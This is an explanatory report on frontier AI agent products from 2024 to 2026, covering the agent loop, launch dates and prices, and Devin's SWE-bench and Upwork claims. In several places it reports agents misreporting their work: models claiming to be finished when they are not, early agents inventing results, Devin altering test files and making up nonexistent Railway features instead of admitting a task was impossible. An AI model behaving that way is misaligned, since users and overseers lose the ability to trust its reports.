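# Frontier AI agent product launches, 2024 to 2026

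## What makes a product an agent rather than a chat assistant?

An AI agent takes a goal, chooses and performs a series of actions with software tools, observes the results and continues until it stops or asks for help. A chat assistant answers one message at a time and leaves any action to the user. Both run on a large language model, a neural network that responds to text, and in newer versions images, by producing text. Between March 2024, when the start-up Cognition announced its programming agent Devin, and late 2026, AI developers went from selling mostly chat assistants to selling agents that write software, operate web browsers, compile research and do office work.

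People disagreed for years about what "agent" meant. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025), a software developer, recalls gathering 211 definitions on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. He blames OpenAI for much of the confusion because its chief executive uses "agent" for any system that works independently, while its product "ChatGPT agent" automates a browser. Willison settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which requires that the tools' results return to the model and that the loop have a stopping condition.

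### The agent loop

Suppose a shop's software has a function that computes discounted prices, and an automated test fails. For a price of 100 and a discount of 10, the function returns 110 instead of 90.

With a chat assistant, a programmer whose code fails a test pastes the function and the error message into the chat. The assistant replies that the function adds a discount it should subtract, and gives a corrected line. The programmer copies the line into the file and runs the tests again. Now a different test fails, because a refund function elsewhere in the program had been compensating for the old mistake. The programmer finds that function, pastes it in and asks again, so the work is a loop that the programmer has to keep going.

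An agent handles the same repair in the steps below. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and runs the loop.

1. **Goal.** The programmer types "make the tests pass". The harness puts this into a prompt, together with general instructions and a list of tools.
2. **Choice of action.** The model produces either a reply to the user or a request for a tool. Here it requests a run of the tests.
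3. **Tool call.** The harness runs them.
4. **Observation.** The harness appends the output, failure included, to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.
5. **Next action.** The model asks to read the file, then to edit it, then to run the tests again. The refund failure arrives as one more observation, and the model asks for the file with the refund function.
6. **Stop or hand back.** Once the tests pass, the model writes a message to the programmer instead of another tool request. It might also stop earlier to ask whether it may touch the refund code.

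*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one user message can trigger hundreds of tool calls. The main output is the edited code, and the final message is often the least important product of the run.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) formally described this pattern before the products launched. At step *t*, the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ), the record of all observations and actions so far, and it picks the next action *a*ₜ with a probability π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) that depends on that record. *ReAct* added "thoughts", which the model writes between actions. A thought doesn't change the outside world or bring back an observation, but it joins the context and so influences later choices.

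Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of steps in code. A script that runs the tests, requests one patch, applies it and quits is a workflow, and it would never have opened the refund file. Developers also commonly set a hard limit on an agent's run, because a model may report that it has finished when it has not. In *RoboARCade* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control simulated robots, an episode ends when the agent reports that the task is done or uses up its budget of steps or time. A separate program then checks the state of the simulator.

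### The model and the harness

A language model produces only text, so it cannot run a test or save a file itself. Some of that text follows a format that the harness recognises as a request. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the usual division of labour, in which the model reasons at each step and the harness executes commands, collects outputs, manages permissions and determines when the loop is done. The last point slightly oversimplifies the process, because in Bolin's account the model ends the turn by writing a message with no tool request, and the harness then returns control to the user.

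The harness also supplies the agent's memory of the task. In Codex, each call to the model includes the conversation so far, which grows with every command and output. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues from there, so the agent's later work depends heavily on what that version keeps.

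Because the two parts are separate, a developer can put one model into very different products. In 2023, GPT-4 answered messages in ChatGPT and also ran inside AutoGPT, an open-source program that fed the model's results back to it in a loop. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 could operate a computer from screenshots, but AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* lists it as a model without scaffolding (another word for a harness). Anthropic shared some demonstration code separately.

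It is hard to tell how much the harness affects a score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores for several models in two harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of factual questions that require browsing and tool use. GPT-4.1 scored nearly the same in both, with 50.3% in the first and 49.7% in the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37.0% in the first and 64.2% in the second, but the higher score came at a higher reasoning setting, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. It is therefore safer to attribute a score to the model and harness together. *RoboARCade* explicitly calls each combination an agent, running Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT models in Codex.

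### Degrees of autonomy

Products that meet the definition still differ in which tools they have, how many steps they take unattended, whether they can change anything outside the conversation, and when they must ask permission. The table compares two versions of ChatGPT with three agents. The entries for Operator, OpenAI's browser agent of January 2025, are based on OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025).

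| System | Tools | Unattended steps | Outside changes | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT at launch (2022) | None | None | None | The user performs every action |
| ChatGPT with plugins (2023) | Up to three plugins at a time | A few per answer | Depend on the plugin | The user picks the plugins beforehand |
| Wikipedia agent of Yao and colleagues | Search, look up, finish | Up to seven | None | Never asks |
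| Codex on the user's computer | Shell commands, web search, tools the user adds | Possibly hundreds | Edits files, runs commands | Depends on the approval setting |
| Operator | A remote browser, by mouse and keyboard | Until it finishes, gets stuck or needs the user | Orders, emails, forms | Before any significant action |

Agents that take more steps do not necessarily need permission more often. Codex may run hundreds of commands without asking for approval, while Operator was supposed to stop before placing a single grocery order. The difference makes sense because a programmer can usually reverse a bad edit, but nobody can unsend an email. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) draws the same contrast between a chatbot's factual error, which misleads a reader, and an agent's deletion of the wrong file, which may be permanent. An agent's errors also accumulate in its environment.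 *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) calls such failures "stateful", meaning that later steps start from whatever damage the earlier ones left.

Developers limit what an agent can do through its harness and, less firmly, through the model's training. In the harness, Codex runs the model's shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which folders they can write to and whether they can reach the network. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Through training, OpenAI taught Operator to hand the browser to the user for logins and payment details, and to decline banking transactions. Such training makes a behaviour likely but does not guarantee it, and OpenAI's wording was that Operator "should ask for approval". A second model watched for suspicious behaviour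 and could pause the task.

### Agents before March 2024

ChatGPT launched in November 2022 as a pure chat assistant. Programmers already had code completion tools, which suggested the next few lines in an editor for them to accept or reject. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services. A separate mode let it read files and write and run code, so a user could upload a sales spreadsheet and get back a total. The user had to choose in advance between that mode and a handful of plugins.

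Open-source developers quickly tried to build systems that could work without a user directing each step. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, and Yohei Nakajima released the similar BabyAGI within days. AutoGPT split an objective into smaller tasks and called GPT-4 repeatedly to carry them out, with access to the web and to files. It became hugely popular on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it did not work very well.

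Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) quantified this difference with *GAIA*, a benchmark of 466 questions at three levels of difficulty. Questions at the easiest level need at most about five steps. They tested GPT-4 on the benchmark in three forms.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
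| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

GPT-4 did best when a person chose its tools. The comparison is not quite fair to AutoGPT, because the researchers picked GPT-4's plugins to suit each question. They also suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 partly explained its poor results. Still, AutoGPT took longer than a person and answered almost no Level 2 questions correctly.

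METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined how agents fail in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave each one twelve tasks. Nine of the 48 runs fully succeeded, all on the same four easy tasks, such as finding a password in a file system. More than half of one agent's failures ended in a repetitive loop. Agents also invented results and misread error messages. One issued a command that would have shut down its own harness if the harness had been running on that machine.

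The 2023 agents struggled with long tasks partly because errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, ten steps succeed about 60% of the time and a hundred steps less than 1% of the time. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes the same compounding in more recent agents. But the formula assumes that no error is ever repaired, and people finish long tasks despite making errors at every stage. The more serious weakness of the 2023 agents was that they seldom noticed or recovered from mistakes. In METR's longest example, a simulated phishing test on a consenting student, the agent began by researching a different person with the same name. It then personalised its message for the wrong person, and more than a hundred actions later it was repeatedly clicking the wrong element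 on a web-hosting site.

Limited memory made the problem worse. When the history outgrew the context window, METR's simplest harness dropped the earliest actions, leaving little to stop the agent from repeating a failed attempt it no longer had a record of. But forgetting can't fully explain the repetition, because Yao and colleagues saw models repeat themselves in runs of only a few steps.

The models had also had little training in this kind of work. They had been trained to predict text and to give answers that people liked, and the harness relied on instructions and a few examples to make them act in a loop. Yao and colleagues found an early sign that training could help. They trained smaller models to imitate 3,000 runs that had ended in correct answers. On multi-step questions, a trained model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) then beat every prompting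 method they tried on a model with 62 billion.

Reinforcement learning goes beyond imitation by having the model attempt a task many times. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Programming tasks like the discount function suit this method because the tests supply the score, so nobody has to write out the correct sequence of steps. If rereading an error message leads to more passing tests, training makes rereading more likely. Developers used the same method to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer or act. An agent can use that text to compare what it expected from a command with what came back. The model behind Operator combined the image understanding of OpenAI's GPT-4o with reasoning that OpenAI attributed to reinforcement learning.

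According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), METR attributes the growing length of the tasks that agents complete mainly to better reliability and error recovery, and less to better reasoning or tool use.

### Two borderline cases

A chat assistant that runs one web search uses a tool and reads the result, but that doesn't make it an agent. In an example from Mialon and colleagues, GPT-4 had to name the city that holds certain insect specimens from Vietnam. It declined to answer without browsing, but with browsing it ran one search, read the result and correctly answered Saint Petersburg. This is still a chat assistant's behaviour, because GPT-4 took only one action and used the result only to write its reply. In another example, GPT-4 was asked about the colour of an object at the end of the film *Goldfinger*. It searched for the scene, evidently learned that the object was a parachute,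 and then searched for the parachute's colour. The second action depended on the first observation, which is a small agent loop, even though people called the product a chatbot. Since one product can behave in both ways, it is more useful to ask what it does routinely. ChatGPT with plugins took well under a minute per question on average and then waited for the next message, so "chat assistant" remains the better name for it.

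A research product can be an agent even if it only reads pages and changes nothing, because the definition doesn't require an agent to alter the world. The Wikipedia agent of Yao and colleagues could only search, look up a phrase and finish, but it chose each search based on the last result and decided when it had enough information. Reading without writing also lowers the stakes, which explains why such an agent can work for a long time without asking permission. But if a programmer lists the pages in advance and the model only summarises each one, the product is a workflow in Anthropic's sense, regardless of how many pages it reads.

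## Which agent products were released, and when?

The first table below dates each launch to the day a developer first publicly offered the agent to at least some people outside the company, such as paying subscribers, selected testers or engineers on a waitlist. A demonstration alone doesn't count. For example, Google previewed Deep Research at an event in August 2024, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Advanced rolls out ‘Deep Research’ as first agentic feature* (2024), but subscribers couldn't use it until 11 December, so the table uses the December date.

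The last column lists the later stages. A research preview or beta is an early release that the developer describes as unfinished. General availability begins when the developer drops that label and the intended customers can buy or use the product. A dash means no later stage is confirmed.

Plus and Pro are ChatGPT subscriptions for individuals, while Team, Business, Enterprise and Edu are for organisations. An API lets a programmer's own software call a model, usually for a charge per token (a word or part of a word).

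| Launch | Product | Developer | First users and price | Model named by the developer | Wider or general access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Mar 2024 | Devin, a coding agent | Cognition | Early access through a waitlist; no price given | None | General availability on 10 Dec 2024, from $500 a month for a team |
| 22 Oct 2024 | Claude computer use | Anthropic | Developers, as a public beta; $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | — |
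| 11 Dec 2024 | Deep Research in Gemini | Google | Gemini Advanced subscribers, in English; $20 a month | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Over 45 languages on 20 Dec 2024; Workspace accounts in Feb 2025 |
| 11 Dec 2024 | Project Mariner, a browser agent | Google | Selected testers; no price given | Gemini 2.0 | Later open to US subscribers on the AI Ultra plan, still as a prototype |
| 11 Dec 2024 | Jules, a coding agent | Google | Selected testers; no price given | Gemini 2.0 | Beta in May 2025; general availability on 6 Aug 2025, with free and paid tiers |
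| 23 Jan 2025 | Operator, a browser agent | OpenAI | Pro subscribers in the US; $200 a month | Computer-Using Agent | Part of ChatGPT agent from 17 July 2025 |
| 2 Feb 2025 | Deep research in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Pro subscribers; $200 a month for up to 100 queries | A version of o3 | Plus on 25 Feb 2025; free users on 24 Apr 2025 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude Code, a coding agent | Anthropic | Limited research preview; no separate price given | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General availability: see the second table |
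| 3 Apr 2025 | Devin 2.0 | Cognition | From $20 a month | None | Press reports disagree on whether this was a beta |
| Apr 2025 | Codex CLI, a coding agent for the terminal | OpenAI | Developers with an API key; the program is open source | o3 and o4-mini | — |
| 16 May 2025 | Codex, a coding agent in the cloud | OpenAI | Pro, Business and Enterprise users; no extra charge at first | codex-1 | Plus on 3 June 2025; general availability: see the second table |
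| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Plus, Pro and Team users; from $20 a month | None in the release notes | Enterprise and Edu on 8 Aug 2025 |
| 22 Apr 2026 | Workspace agents in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans; free until 6 May 2026, then credits | None, but "powered by Codex" | — |
| Week of 19 May 2026 | Gemini Spark, a personal agent | Google | Selected testers; no price given | None | Beta planned for the next week, for US subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month |
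| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work, an agent for office work | OpenAI | Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, within their plans' usage limits | GPT-5.6 | Plus and Business planned for the following days |

The months in the second table are provisional because they have not been confirmed against the developers' own announcements. Readers can use them to put the launches in order, but not to count the days between them.

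| Provisional month | Product or stage | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Mar 2025 | Manus, a general-purpose agent | Butterfly Effect |
| May 2025 | Claude Code, general availability | Anthropic |
| June 2025 | Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal | Google |
| Oct 2025 | Codex, general availability | OpenAI |
| Oct 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model for developers of browser agents | Google |
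| Nov 2025 | Antigravity, a programming environment built around agents | Google |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini Agent, an agent in the Gemini app | Google |
| Jan 2026 | Claude Cowork, an agent for office work | Anthropic |
| Feb 2026 | Codex desktop app | OpenAI |

Microsoft also launched Copilot Cowork in 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI unveils AI agent to complete work tasks across apps* (2026) places the launch shortly after Claude Cowork's and before ChatGPT Work's, but gives no date. Neither table covers launches after July 2026.

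### Announcement, preview and general availability

Devin's release can be dated to its public announcement on 12 March 2024 (Wu, 2024, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*) or to 10 December 2024, when any engineering team could sign up and buy it (Cognition, 2024, *Devin is now generally available*). In March, Cognition was still adding capacity and asked engineers to join a waitlist. Some customers had access by June, when Cognition was describing its work on Devin with a range of companies.

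General availability opened Devin to the public, but it mostly changed the status of Codex, which many people could already use. OpenAI began giving Codex to subscribers on three plans the day it published *Introducing Codex* (2025), and Plus subscribers got it less than three weeks later. OpenAI still called it a research preview. Users couldn't give it images or correct it mid-task, and at first it had no internet access while it worked. In a later review of 2025, OpenAI described Codex's tools for the terminal, the web and code editors as "production-ready", which is a judgement of quality rather than a dated release stage.

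The labels are also a poor guide to how many people had access. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) offered an "experimental" beta to developers on its own API and on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Three months later, only subscribers to OpenAI's $200 plan in one country could use Operator. Anyone with programming skills could use Claude's computer use feature sooner and more cheaply, but had to build the surrounding product themselves.

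Jules is the hardest product to assign a launch date. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind presented it in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* on 11 December 2024, the same day Citron (2024) announced Deep Research for subscribers in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*. They described Jules as an experiment alongside Project Mariner and referred to trusted testers for the prototypes as a group, without specifying how many had Jules. Yet Google's *Jules is out of beta!* (2025) dates the "launch" to two months before August 2025, so the company was counting from the public beta. SiliconANGLE's *Google makes Jules, its AI coding agent, available to everyone* (2025) dates the reveal to December, the beta to May and general availability to August. Counting the public beta as the launch, as Google does, would put Jules about five months later than the first table does.

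Some press reports also give wrong or conflicting launch details. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) and Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026) both date Mariner's debut to Google's I/O conference in 2025, but testers began using it in December 2024. SiliconANGLE (2025) described Devin 2.0 as a beta test, while VentureBeat's *Devin 2.0 is here* described it as generally available. The date for Claude Code, 24 February 2025, comes from Notebookcheck's copy of Anthropic's announcement.

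### First prices

The prices aren't directly comparable, because some are for subscriptions to many features and others are for each unit of work. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus just got a huge deep research upgrade* listed ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month and Plus at $20 in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the feature for Pro subscribers, with a limit of 100 queries a month. Plus subscribers got 10 a month a few weeks later. Someone who used the whole allowance and nothing else in the subscription would have paid $2 per query on either plan. Google's initial price for its own Deep Research had been lower, at $20 a month, according to CXM's *Google Gemini expands with Deep Research and 2.0 Flash*.

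Anthropic didn't set a separate launch price for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* gives only one relevant price, the model's, which was the same as its predecessors'. The computer-use price in the first table is also based on the model's price. A coding agent rereads its growing history at each step, so a per-token price doesn't show how much a task will cost.

Devin initially cost $500 for an engineering team of any size, though SiliconANGLE later incorrectly described the price as $500 per user. Devin 2.0 cut the minimum payment to $20, which bought about nine "Agent Compute Units" at $2.25 each. These units are Cognition's measure of the computing resources Devin consumes, so a heavy user could still run up a large bill.

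The later office agents also combine subscriptions with usage charges. *ChatGPT workspace agents launch for business teams* (James, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered workspace agents free for two weeks before charging credits. ChatGPT Work draws on a subscription's included usage, and NeuronFeed's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work for autonomous workplace tasks* adds that a complex task may use more of it than an ordinary chat. Google required one of its two AI Ultra plans for Gemini Spark, and at the same time introduced the $100 plan and cut the other from $250 to $200 (Google, 2026).

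### Models behind the launches

A product's launch date doesn't indicate which model it used. Google released Deep Research with Gemini 1.5 Pro on the day it announced Gemini 2.0. OpenAI used a version of o3 in deep research while o3 itself was still "upcoming". Cognition didn't name the model behind Devin, but VentureBeat later reported that earlier versions had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o series.

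The name "Codex" refers to more than one product. Codex CLI runs in a terminal on the programmer's computer, while the Codex released in May 2025 works in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 2026) uses the name for the technology behind agents that also write reports and answer messages.

### Mergers, new names and closures

Operator lasted less than six months as a separate product. OpenAI moved its main functions into ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and announced in *ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the separate Operator site would close in the following weeks. ChatGPT agent also gained research abilities and a visual browser, but the original deep research remained as its own menu option, so Geo News is only partly right to describe deep research as merged into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI was still updating deep research in February 2026, when it let users interrupt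 a run and restrict searches to trusted sites.

Google closed Project Mariner on 4 May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* had still described the agent as a research prototype after it opened to paying subscribers. Google moved most of its features to Gemini Agent and the Gemini API, and *Google shuts down Project Mariner* (2026) also lists AI Mode, part of Google's search service. The same article gives 19 May as the scheduled start of Google's 2026 conference, and this report uses that to date Gemini Spark.

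OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent with Codex technology built in. In the latest merger, the company also merged the Codex desktop app into a new ChatGPT app. NeuronFeed reports that Codex remained a separate view in the new app, and that the old ChatGPT desktop app became "ChatGPT Classic", with only basic chat.

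## What did Devin show in March 2024?

Devin fixed about one in seven reported bugs from real software projects, finding the relevant code itself. This was far above other published scores at the time, but within three weeks researchers at Princeton nearly matched it with an off-the-shelf GPT-4 model and an open-source harness. Cognition also claimed that Devin could do paid freelance work, but that claim did not hold up well.

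### How Devin worked

A user described a task to Devin in plain language. Devin made a plan and carried it out with a shell (a window for typed commands), a code editor and a web browser, all inside a sandbox. Wu gave the example of a bug in how sympy, an open-source algebra program, calculated logarithms. Devin set up the software, reproduced the bug, changed the code and tested the change. Users could watch and send corrections as Devin worked.

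In September 2024, Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* gave a little more detail, describing Devin as a "compound AI system" that uses separate calls to language models to plan, act, evaluate results and use tools. By then, the customer version relied on models that Cognition had trained further on its own data. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, traces the idea for Devin to late 2023, when the team combined models like GPT-4 with reinforcement learning.

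### SWE-bench and Cognition's test

Cognition's main evidence was Devin's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 issues.

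For each issue, a system receives the text of the report and the code as it stood at the time, and must produce a set of edits, called a patch. A separate program applies the patch and runs the tests. The issue counts as solved only if every test passes, including older tests that check whether the patch broke something else. The average project has 438,000 lines of code and the average correct fix changes about 33, so much of the difficulty is finding the right place to edit.

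Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) covers 570 issues, which the company chose at random to save time. Devin received each issue and a copy of the code without any later changes, and it had 45 minutes to work. Before grading, Cognition restored any test files that Devin had altered. Devin solved 79 issues (13.86%). Cognition checked the successful runs by hand to make sure Devin hadn't found the real fix online. It also acknowledged that Devin's models had seen these projects' code in training, although the same was true of the models it compared Devin with.

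Of the runs that passed, 72% took more than ten minutes, and Cognition suggested that repeated attempts had helped. This is weak evidence without the same figure for failed runs, which may have taken even longer. One run on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is stronger evidence. The issue text included a suggested line of code that used a variable before it was defined. Devin copied the line, ran the tests, got an error and corrected the code. Agents in 2023 rarely recovered from their own mistakes like this. On another scikit-learn issue, Devin had to add the same option to all of the library's datasets, but it missed two and failed.

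In a separate experiment, Cognition gave Devin the final tests along with each of 100 sampled issues, and Devin solved 23% of them. That number isn't comparable with other SWE-bench scores, but it shows that some of Devin's failures were due to flaws in the benchmark. For example, one test for Django, a toolkit for building websites, requires an error message whose exact wording isn't in the issue, so nobody could reliably pass it without seeing the test.

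### The comparison with earlier scores

Cognition compared Devin's 13.86% with two earlier results, 1.96% and 4.80%. Both came from Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, which Jimenez and colleagues had used without an agent loop. Claude 2 received one prompt and wrote one patch, and it couldn't open another file, run the code or check whether the patch worked.

The two scores differ in how Claude 2 got its files. For the 1.96% score, a keyword search picked them. With space for 27,000 tokens, in almost half of the issues the search found none of the files that needed changing. For the 4.80% score, Claude 2 received exactly the files that the real fix had changed. Claude 2 also wrote its patches without feedback, so many of them didn't match the code well enough to apply. In the keyword-search setting, only 43% did. An agent that edits files directly and rereads them has much less trouble with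 this.

Cognition acknowledges in its technical report that neither setting used to test the other models is "strictly comparable" to Devin's. The launch post three days earlier had given a different impression, with a note describing Devin as "unassisted" and the other models as "assisted" because they had been told which files to edit. One reader quoted in *Introducing Devin*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the results "even more impressive" for this reason. But Devin had a working computer and 45 minutes per issue, which is much more assistance than a list of files.

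### How much of the gain came from the harness?

Princeton's SWE-agent offers the best evidence on this question because its developers published the code and named the model. noze's *SWE-agent* dates the agent's release to 2 April 2024, three weeks after Devin's announcement. Seven people built it over six months, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI coding agents*, so they must have started well before Devin was announced.

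The open-source agent SWE-agent initially scored 12.29%, according to The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition AI*. The full paper, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), reports 12.47% on all 2,294 issues, using GPT-4 Turbo. Devin's lead of 1.4 percentage points over that score could easily be chance, since Devin was tested on a sample of 570 issues, which has a margin of error of almost three points in either direction.

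The table compares the same models in different settings. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 more self-contained issues.

| Setting | Model | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, files found by keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 2.67% |
| One patch, files found by keyword search | Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 4.33% |
| Agent with a plain shell | GPT-4 Turbo | — | 11.00% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.47% | 18.00% |
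| SWE-agent | Claude 3 Opus | 10.46% | 13.00% |
| Devin, on 570 issues | Not named | 13.86% | — |

GPT-4 Turbo's score rose more than ninefold on the full benchmark with no change to the model. The Lite results show that a little over half of the gain came from letting the model run commands in an ordinary shell and see the results. The rest came from tools that Yang and colleagues designed specifically for language models.

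These tools were fairly simple. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, a search command returned at most 50 matches, and an editing command rejected changes that broke the code's syntax. Small details of their design had large effects. On SWE-bench Lite, the score fell from 18% to 10.3% without the editing command, and to 12.7% when the viewer showed entire files. An alternative search tool that displayed matches one by one was worse than no search tool, because the model tended to page through every match and use up its budget.

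Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo's successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while its failed runs averaged 21. This is another reason to doubt that Devin's long passing runs show that persistence helps.

The model still mattered. Yang and colleagues found that several others, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, performed poorly as agents, often because their context windows were too small. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo at writing a single patch without tools but did worse in SWE-agent, which the team had developed around GPT-4 Turbo. So a model's score without tools didn't predict its performance in a particular harness.

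SWE-agent shows that a good harness around an existing model was enough to reach roughly Devin's score, though Cognition's own training may have contributed to Devin's result. The harness alone doesn't explain later progress. In July 2025 the SWE-bench website announced that mini-SWE-agent, a harness of 100 lines of Python, had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified. Verified is a different, human-checked set of issues, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a strong result with such a small harness suggests that most of the improvement came from better models.

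### The Upwork demonstration

Cognition also said in its launch post that it had given Devin "real jobs on Upwork", a website where clients hire freelancers, and that "it could do those too". A video showed Devin getting a computer-vision model to run and writing a report on the results. The company's announcement, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, made the stronger claim that Devin had "completed real jobs".

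In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a detailed rebuttal. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarises the dispute. The client wanted detailed instructions for running some existing models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the job posting, which didn't mention the instructions, and told it to work out the rest, so Devin did a different job from the one the client had posted.

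The video also appeared to show Devin finding and fixing a bug that others had missed. In fact, the bug was in a file that Devin had created. Brown did the job as posted in about half an hour, whereas Devin seemed to need more than six hours, according to Palazzolo (2024), in The Information's *When Does ‘Fake It Till You Make It’ Just Become ‘Faking It’?*

Neither 80 Level's article nor Cognition's September 2024 post on how it evaluates Devin includes a reply from Cognition to the objections. Devin did get unfamiliar software to run, but the objections undermine the claim that it had completed the job. Even a flawless video would have been weak evidence of how often Devin succeeds, because Cognition chose the example. *Introducing Devin* raises the question of whether Devin could do real Upwork jobs "13.8% of the time", but that number came from SWE-bench, not from freelance work.

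### Hands-on tests

Few people outside Cognition could check its claims about Devin until the product went on general sale in December 2024. Answer.AI, a small AI research company, then published the most detailed independent trial, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Its staff gave Devin 20 tasks from their own work and counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results.

| Type of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
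|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin's first task was to copy data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation for both services, guided the user through the menus needed to grant access, and wrote a working script. The task took about an hour but only a few minutes of the user's time.

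On other tasks, using Devin took more time than it saved. One employee spent several hours trying to get Devin to add a feature, then gave up and wrote it themselves in about 90 minutes. Another asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which Railway doesn't allow. Devin spent over a day trying and made up Railway features instead of reporting that the task was impossible.

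The team said it couldn't predict which tasks would work. Its results suggest a pattern, because all three successes were new projects or research, and none of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded. This would happen about one time in seven if the successes were scattered at random, so the pattern may not be real. If it is, Devin was worse at the kind of work Cognition had used to promote it, since the benchmark Cognition cited consisted entirely of changes to existing code.

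The trial is an imperfect measure of Devin. Three of the five failed modifications involved nbdev, an unusual programming tool that Answer.AI relies on, so another company might have got better results. The team also graded by its own judgement, sometimes generously. It counted research on a chatbot as a success although the sample code wasn't fully correct.

A second test had similar results. An engineer at Liquid AI gave Devin ten tasks on a chat application and described them in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin fully completed one task, the simplest, and partly completed another, at a total cost of $212.

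### From general availability to 2026

Between March and December 2024, Cognition changed both the models behind Devin and the way people worked with it. In September it tested a simplified version of Devin in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 replaced GPT-4o in some roles, and it reported significantly better results on an internal benchmark. In one task, a program crashed with an error that mentioned a package called "emoji". The fix was to install an older version of the package, but the explanation was on a different package's web page. Devin often went wrong here when it used GPT-4o, but consistently looked up the answer when it used o1-preview.

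Cognition also reported that the version its customers used scored 74.2% on this benchmark. Cognition wrote the tasks itself, trained Devin on other tasks from the same collection and used AI agents to grade some of the results, so the score doesn't show that Devin had improved fivefold since March.

By general availability, users could also assign Devin tasks from their code editor and correct its work through pull request comments, according to Cognition's December update. Anthropic reports on a customer page that merged pull requests per week increased 3.5 times after Cognition adopted "Claude Sonnet 3.6", a common name for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. Anthropic sells the model, and the figure doesn't measure Devin's success rate, because merged pull requests can also rise when people assign more work.

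The Liquid AI engineer had become more positive about Devin by April 2025. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), he compares it to having three to five interns per engineer and says he now also pays for it for his own projects. He puts the limit at about five because an engineer still has to finish Devin's work, and he writes that Devin fails as soon as a task becomes slightly more complex. An agent with a low success rate can evidently be worth paying for if its user learns which tasks to give it.

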